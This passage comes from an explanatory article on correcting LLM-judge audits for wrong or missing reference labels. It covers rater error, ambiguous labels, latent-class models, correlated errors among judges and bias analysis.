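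The usual intervals can fail for very small samples because they assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test that compares two systems without this assumption, by repeatedly flipping the signs of the differences between them. The test assumes instead that the differences are distributed symmetrically around their average, which may not hold either.

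A small sample can also make the judge look perfect. In the running example, about 13% of random samples of 30 contain none of the judge's mistakes. Arawjo's remedy is to add one invented false positive and one invented miss to the labelled sample for each system, and to disclose the addition. The invented cases resemble the imaginary observations in Lee and colleagues' interval.

Feng and colleagues warn against choosing a judge with the same labels that are used to measure its errors. The warning also applies to adjusting the judge's prompt, and Arawjo recommends making even informal adjustments on separate outputs.

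## When the reference labels are wrong or missing

All the corrections so far assume the reference labels are correct. If some are wrong, an auditor can reject a good judge or make an accurate rate wrong by correcting it.

Suppose a judge labels all 1,000 responses in the running example perfectly, but the people who check it have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. They recognise 90 of the 100 harmful responses and wrongly call 45 of the 900 harmless ones harmful.

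| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| People say harmless | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge flags only 90 of the 135 responses that people call harmful, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.67. The people are wrong in all 55 disagreements, but these are counted as the judge's errors. Prediction-powered inference would then change the estimated rate of harmful responses from 10%, which is right, to 13.5%, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without removing the error.

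Conversely, a judge that made all the same mistakes as the human labellers would appear perfect, even though a third of the responses it flagged would be harmless.

Reference labels fail for several reasons, and the remedies differ. Raters make mistakes. They also disagree for good reasons when the instructions allow more than one answer. Even a label everyone agrees on may not capture the concept the audit is about.

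### Mistakes by raters

Careless mistakes mostly disappear if several people label each response. If three raters with the error rates above made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.99, and the perfect judge's apparent sensitivity would rise to 0.94. A majority vote helps much less when all three raters misjudge the same misleading response.

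Many projects therefore have an expert settle some of the labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend DSL to this arrangement. The judge labels every output, ordinary raters label a random sample, and experts reread a random part of that sample. The method first corrects the raters with the experts' labels:

corrected human label = prediction + (V/ρ) × (expert's label − prediction)

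V is 1 if an expert has read the output and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the probability that an expert reads it. The prediction is an estimate of the expert's label based on the raters' labels, the judge's score and other features. DSL then uses the corrected human labels to correct the judge.

As an example of the first step, suppose the prediction is the raters' label and experts reread a random fifth of the 1,000 responses in the table. On average, they reread 27 of the 135 responses that the raters called harmful and find that 9 are harmless. They also reread 173 of the others and find that 2 are harmful. Because the experts reread one response in five, each error they find counts as five, and the corrected count of harmful responses is 135 − 45 + 10 = 100.

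Experts can concentrate on responses where the raters disagree, but they must also read some where the raters agree, each selected with a known probability. Otherwise they would miss the mistakes that the raters share.

In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, the method's confidence intervals contained the target value about as often as they should. When the raters' labels helped predict the experts', the method's typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the experts' labels alone. Matching that error without the raters would take very roughly 25% to 45% more expert labels. But the method treats whatever label the expert procedure would assign as the truth, so if the experts are wrong about what is harmful, the corrected rate will be wrong too.

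### Instructions that allow more than one answer

A rater asked whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" defensible, but the form accepts only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this *forced choice* with a *response set*, in which the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable. They prove that if the form has no option for "either", forced choices are not enough to work out the response sets, even if raters never make a mistake.

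An audit's counts can depend on whether raters must choose one label or can accept every label they find reasonable. Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 70 choose "not toxic or hard to say", but 21 of those 70 would also have accepted "toxic". Then 51 raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A platform that removes comments when at least half of raters find "toxic" reasonable would remove this one, but a majority vote on the forced choices would keep it.

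Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as judges on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments with toxicity ratings. The dataset contains only forced choices, so they had to assume what share of the raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet always ranked as the best judge by agreement with the majority label. The table shows, for two of the judges, the share of keep-or-remove decisions that matched those of the human raters under the 50% rule.

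| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

At an assumed share of 30%, the usual method selects a judge that does 34% worse than the best available. At 20% or below, it selects the best one. Since nobody knows the real share, the experiment doesn't establish that Mistral Small is the better judge. It shows that people can't tell which judge is better from labels of the existing kind, however many they collect.

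The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it. An auditor can also report two rates. If raters find 80 of 1,000 responses clearly harmful and another 50 arguably harmful, the rate is 8% without the arguable cases and 13% with them. Choosing between the two is a policy decision that can't be settled with statistics.

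### Perceived gender as a measurement

Gender labels are the most disputed of the labels that may not capture the right concept. People in generated images have only a perceived gender, but real people also have a gender identity, which a classifier can get wrong. Evan Dong and Angelina Wang argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that labels for perceived gender can still be valid in an audit.

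Dong and Wang separate the question of whether a gender prediction is legitimate from the question of whether a set of predictions measures a disparity accurately. Critics and defenders of gender prediction often confuse the two. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they argue that every gender prediction does this to some degree. An employer who rejects applicants with women's names is reacting to the gender that the names suggest, so perceived gender is a better reference label than gender identity for measuring that kind of discrimination. Dong and Wang use the word "imputation" for predictions that serve only to describe groups or to motivate structural changes.

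Using classifiers to infer gender raises serious objections. Misgendering harms people directly, and a classifier with two labels treats gender as binary, fixed and readable from a face or a name. The same classifier can also be used for other purposes, such as policing who enters a bathroom. Dong and Wang accept these points and criticise researchers who relegate them to a footnote.

The objection is also about measurement. Dong and Wang borrow the writer Julia Serano's distinction between sexism against women and femininity and sexism against people who depart from gender norms. An audit that imputes gender can measure the first kind but is badly suited to measuring the second. If a hiring tool rejected every nonbinary applicant, an audit that sorted everyone into men and women could find equal rejection rates for the two groups and report no disparity. A validation sample would not reveal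 the problem if its reference labels had the same two categories.

Dong and Wang would allow imputation only where it helps fight discrimination in a way no other reasonable method can, and does as little harm as possible. By that standard, imputation is much easier to justify for a million generated images than for applicants whom a company could ask.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

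Veterinary researchers often have no perfect test for an infection, so they compare several imperfect ones. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that using two tests on two populations can be enough to estimate both tests' error rates and the true infection rate in each population. Models of this kind are called latent-class models because they treat the true status as a hidden, or "latent", class.

The method needs three assumptions. The two populations must have different true rates, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains the last condition in plain terms: if we already know an animal's true status, the result of one test tells us nothing more about the result of the other. The chance that two judges both flag a response from a given chatbot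 is then:

share flagged by both = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × true rate + false positive rate₁ × false positive rate₂ × (1 − true rate)

Whether the data can determine the unknowns is partly a matter of counting. With two judges and one chatbot, the table of verdicts supplies three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and a true rate. A second chatbot supplies three more proportions and adds only one unknown, which makes six of each. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general condition for S populations and R tests:

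S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1)

With three judges, the auditor therefore needs only one chatbot. When two chatbots are used, their true rates must differ, because otherwise the second table adds no information. The auditor also has to assume that the judges are better than chance, since swapping "harmful" and "harmless" throughout would fit the data equally well.

The calculation is easy to follow if both judges have the same error rates. The formula then simplifies to a straight line:

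share flagged by both = (sensitivity + false positive rate) × flagged rate − sensitivity × false positive rate

Two judges like the one in the running example rate two chatbots with true rates of 10% and 40%. Each judge flags 12.5% of the first chatbot's responses and 35% of the second's. If the judges' errors are independent, 6.6% of the first chatbot's responses and 25.8% of the second's are flagged by both. The slope of the line is 0.85, which is the sum of the judges' sensitivity and false positive rate, and the product of those two rates is 0.04. The auditor can therefore recover a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 without any human labels.

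Now let the judges share some of their errors while keeping the same individual error rates:

| Errors | Flagged by both (first, second chatbot) | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Estimated true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.6%, 25.8% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 10%, 40% |
| Half of each judge's errors coincide with the other's | 9.3%, 29.5% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 12%, 38% |
| All coincide | 12.5%, 35% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5%, 35% |

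Agreement counts as accuracy in this model, so two judges that make identical mistakes look perfect. An auditor would get no warning from the fit, because there are as many unknowns as proportions and each row therefore fits its data exactly. The assumption that error rates are equal on both chatbots is just as doubtful, because Li's coding judges violated this same assumption of non-differential error.

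Even when the assumptions hold, the method needs a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper about planning a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, calculated that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points.

Dawid and Skene's model, from 1979, handles any number of labellers and is common in work with crowdsourced labels. It usually starts from the majority vote and repeats two steps until the results settle:

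1. Treat the current estimates of the true labels as correct, and estimate each judge's error rates from them.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each response is harmful.

The second step multiplies the evidence from each vote, so errors that judges share distort the result. If two of three judges like the one in the running example flag a response and the third passes it, the model gives an 86% chance that the response is harmful. But if one of the two judges that flagged it always copies the other, there are only two independent votes, one each way, and the chance is 27%.

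### How many errors language-model judges share

Recent measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. As mentioned earlier, accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer do too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

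effective number = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual error rates were predicted to reach 94%. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene model and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual and predicted accuracy.

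Stronger judges still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier judges and five weaker open models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

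Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, all the judges that get the item right appear to err together. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three otherwise independent judges that each seemed 92% accurate would have an error correlation of 0.4 to 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had little effect on their ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter, so the size of the effect for frontier judges is still an open question.

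*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the same difficulty. It found that language models' errors were correlated even with those of a different kind of judge. It lists shared training as a possible reason, but also unstated rating conventions and disagreement among raters.

Researchers have built latent-class models that allow for dependent errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges directly. It argues that sorting judges into separate families would miss much of this dependence, because training data, architectures and prompts overlap in many ways. Models that allow for dependence have more unknowns, so they need more judges, more populations or outside information. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of tests for a pig disease, warns that the estimates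 always depend to some extent on the model chosen. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find out which errors the judges share. This is sensible, but it again requires reference labels.

### Reporting a range

An auditor without trustworthy labels can still estimate a range for the true rate by assuming limits on the judge's error rates. Epidemiologists call this quantitative bias analysis. It resembles the bounds on disparities calculated from inferred race, except that the limits here are the auditor's assumptions.

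The flagged rate rules out very little by itself. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, note that this rate must lie between the false positive rate and the sensitivity. Apart from sampling error, a flagged rate of 12.5% therefore means specificity is at least 0.875. The true rate of harmful responses could still be zero, if specificity is exactly 0.875 and all the flags are false, or 100%, if sensitivity is only 0.125.

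Reasonable limits narrow this a good deal. With sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity anywhere from 0.93 to 0.97, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of 7.5% to 12.3%. Varying sensitivity as well gives:

| | Specificity 0.93 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.70 | 8.7% | 11.5% | 14.2% |
| Sensitivity 0.80 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Sensitivity 0.90 | 6.6% | 8.8% | 10.9% |

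Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, call a table like this a multidimensional analysis. A tipping-point analysis instead finds how bad the judge would have to be to overturn a conclusion. With sensitivity at 0.80, the conclusion that more than 8% of responses are harmful holds unless specificity is below about 0.934. Readers can then decide whether a specificity that low is plausible.

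The table gives no idea which of its cells are likely. A probabilistic analysis does, in five steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution for sensitivity and another for specificity.
2. Draw one value at random from each.
3. Correct the flagged rate with those values, and discard the draw if the result is impossible.
4. Add random sampling error for the number of responses judged.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

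The usual choice of distribution for a proportion is the beta distribution. *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood* gives a way to obtain one from a best guess x and a plausible range from L to U:

sd = (U − L) / (2 × 1.96)

α = x × [x(1 − x)/sd² − 1]

β = (1 − x) × [x(1 − x)/sd² − 1]

For a specificity of 0.95 with a range of 0.93 to 0.97, α is about 432 and β about 23. An auditor who had checked 455 harmless responses and found 23 false positives would be roughly this confident, so auditors can use these counts to judge whether the range reflects what they know. With this distribution, and a sensitivity of 0.80 with a range of 0.70 to 0.90, the analysis gives a true rate of about 6% to 14% in the running example.

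If the auditor has to discard a large share of the draws, the assumed error rates fit the data badly. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that detects strokes on CT scans, reports this share. The reference standard was a consensus of radiologists. The researchers drew 50,000 pairs of error rates for the radiologists and recalculated the software's accuracy for each pair.

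A fully Bayesian analysis also lets the data shift the assumed distributions. A judge that flags 3% of responses, for example, can hardly have a specificity of 0.93. Gustafson and McCandless applied this method to a study from the 1970s that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer. The original odds ratio was 2.75, with an interval of 1.7 to 4.6. After they allowed for errors in who counted as a coffee drinker, assuming the same error rates for patients and controls, the interval ran from 2.0 to 75. Later research largely refuted the link. The adjustment moved the estimate further from the truth because it assumed that misclassification was the study's only flaw.

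Bias analysis is still uncommon even in medicine. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical studies in which 44% mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of those investigated or corrected it.

### Assuming the wrong kind of error

The most important assumption in a comparison is about whether the error rates are the same in both groups. Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014), in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. They simulated 10,000 people with no association between an exposure and a disease, so the true odds ratio was 1. They introduced errors in the exposure, which corresponds to the group label in an audit, and corrected the results under different assumptions. Where the error rates differed between people with and without the disease, the difference was only 0.05.

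| Actual errors | Uncorrected odds ratio | Corrected, assuming equal error rates | Corrected, assuming fewer errors in people with the disease | Corrected, assuming more errors in people with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 0.43 |
| Fewer errors in people with the disease | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| More errors in people with the disease | 1.42 | 1.95 | 2.46 | 1.01 |

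Correcting under the right assumption removes the bias, but correcting under any wrong one gives a worse answer than not correcting. The corrections were probabilistic and allowed each error rate to vary by 0.05 in either direction, but this did not make up for a wrong assumption.

They found much the same in a health survey of 8,123 American women, which recorded both reported and measured weight and height. The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 with measured obesity and 5.53 with reported obesity. Corrections based on error rates from published studies gave 6.4 to 9.4. Only the lowest, based on the assumption that women with diabetes reported more accurately, was closer to the measured figure than the uncorrected one was. All of them rightly indicated that self-reports understated the association, so the range was more useful for the direction of the bias than for its size.

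Economists have reached a similar conclusion by checking survey answers against government records. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, found that corrections based on the false assumption that errors were unrelated to people's characteristics made the bias worse in every case they examined.

A wrong assumption can make a false result look robust. Systems A and B from the earlier example are equally harmful, but the judge flags 12.5% of A's responses and 17% of B's because its specificity is lower on B. An auditor who varies specificity from 0.93 to 0.97, using the same value for both systems each time, gets a corrected gap of 5.8 to 6.2 points, a narrow range that excludes the true gap of zero. If specificity can differ between the systems within those limits, the range widens to 1.4 to 10.6 points. It still excludes zero because the judge's actual specificity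 on B is 0.90, outside the assumed limits.

Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to report results under several assumptions about the kind of error. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* follows this approach, with one analysis that assumes equal error rates and two that allow them to differ.

### Limits learned from a few labels

Bias analysis can also be combined with hand labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small hand-labelled sample and a large set of outputs that only the judge has labelled. Its method finds the true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that together make all the observed labels most probable, considering only error rates within set limits. The limits prevent implausible estimates when there are few hand labels.

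An auditor could take the limits from outside knowledge of the judge. In the paper, they are 75% intervals for each error rate, calculated from the hand-labelled sample, so the method still needs reference labels, though fewer. If the sample contains ten harmful responses and the judge catches all of them, the limits on sensitivity are 0.83 to 0.99. These limits sensibly exclude a perfect judge, but they also exclude 0.80, the true sensitivity in the running example.

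When the limits exclude the true error rates, the estimate is biased, and judging more outputs does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that, as with the Rogan–Gladen correction, errors in the false positive rate matter most when failures are rare.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar corrections. A version that set separate limits for different levels of the judge's confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. These gains were equivalent to having roughly 10% and 40% more hand labels, and they were largest when labels were scarce. The theory does not yet cover using the same labels both to set the limits and to estimate the rate. The tests also treated the human labels as correct, so any mistakes the raters made would carry over into the corrected rate.
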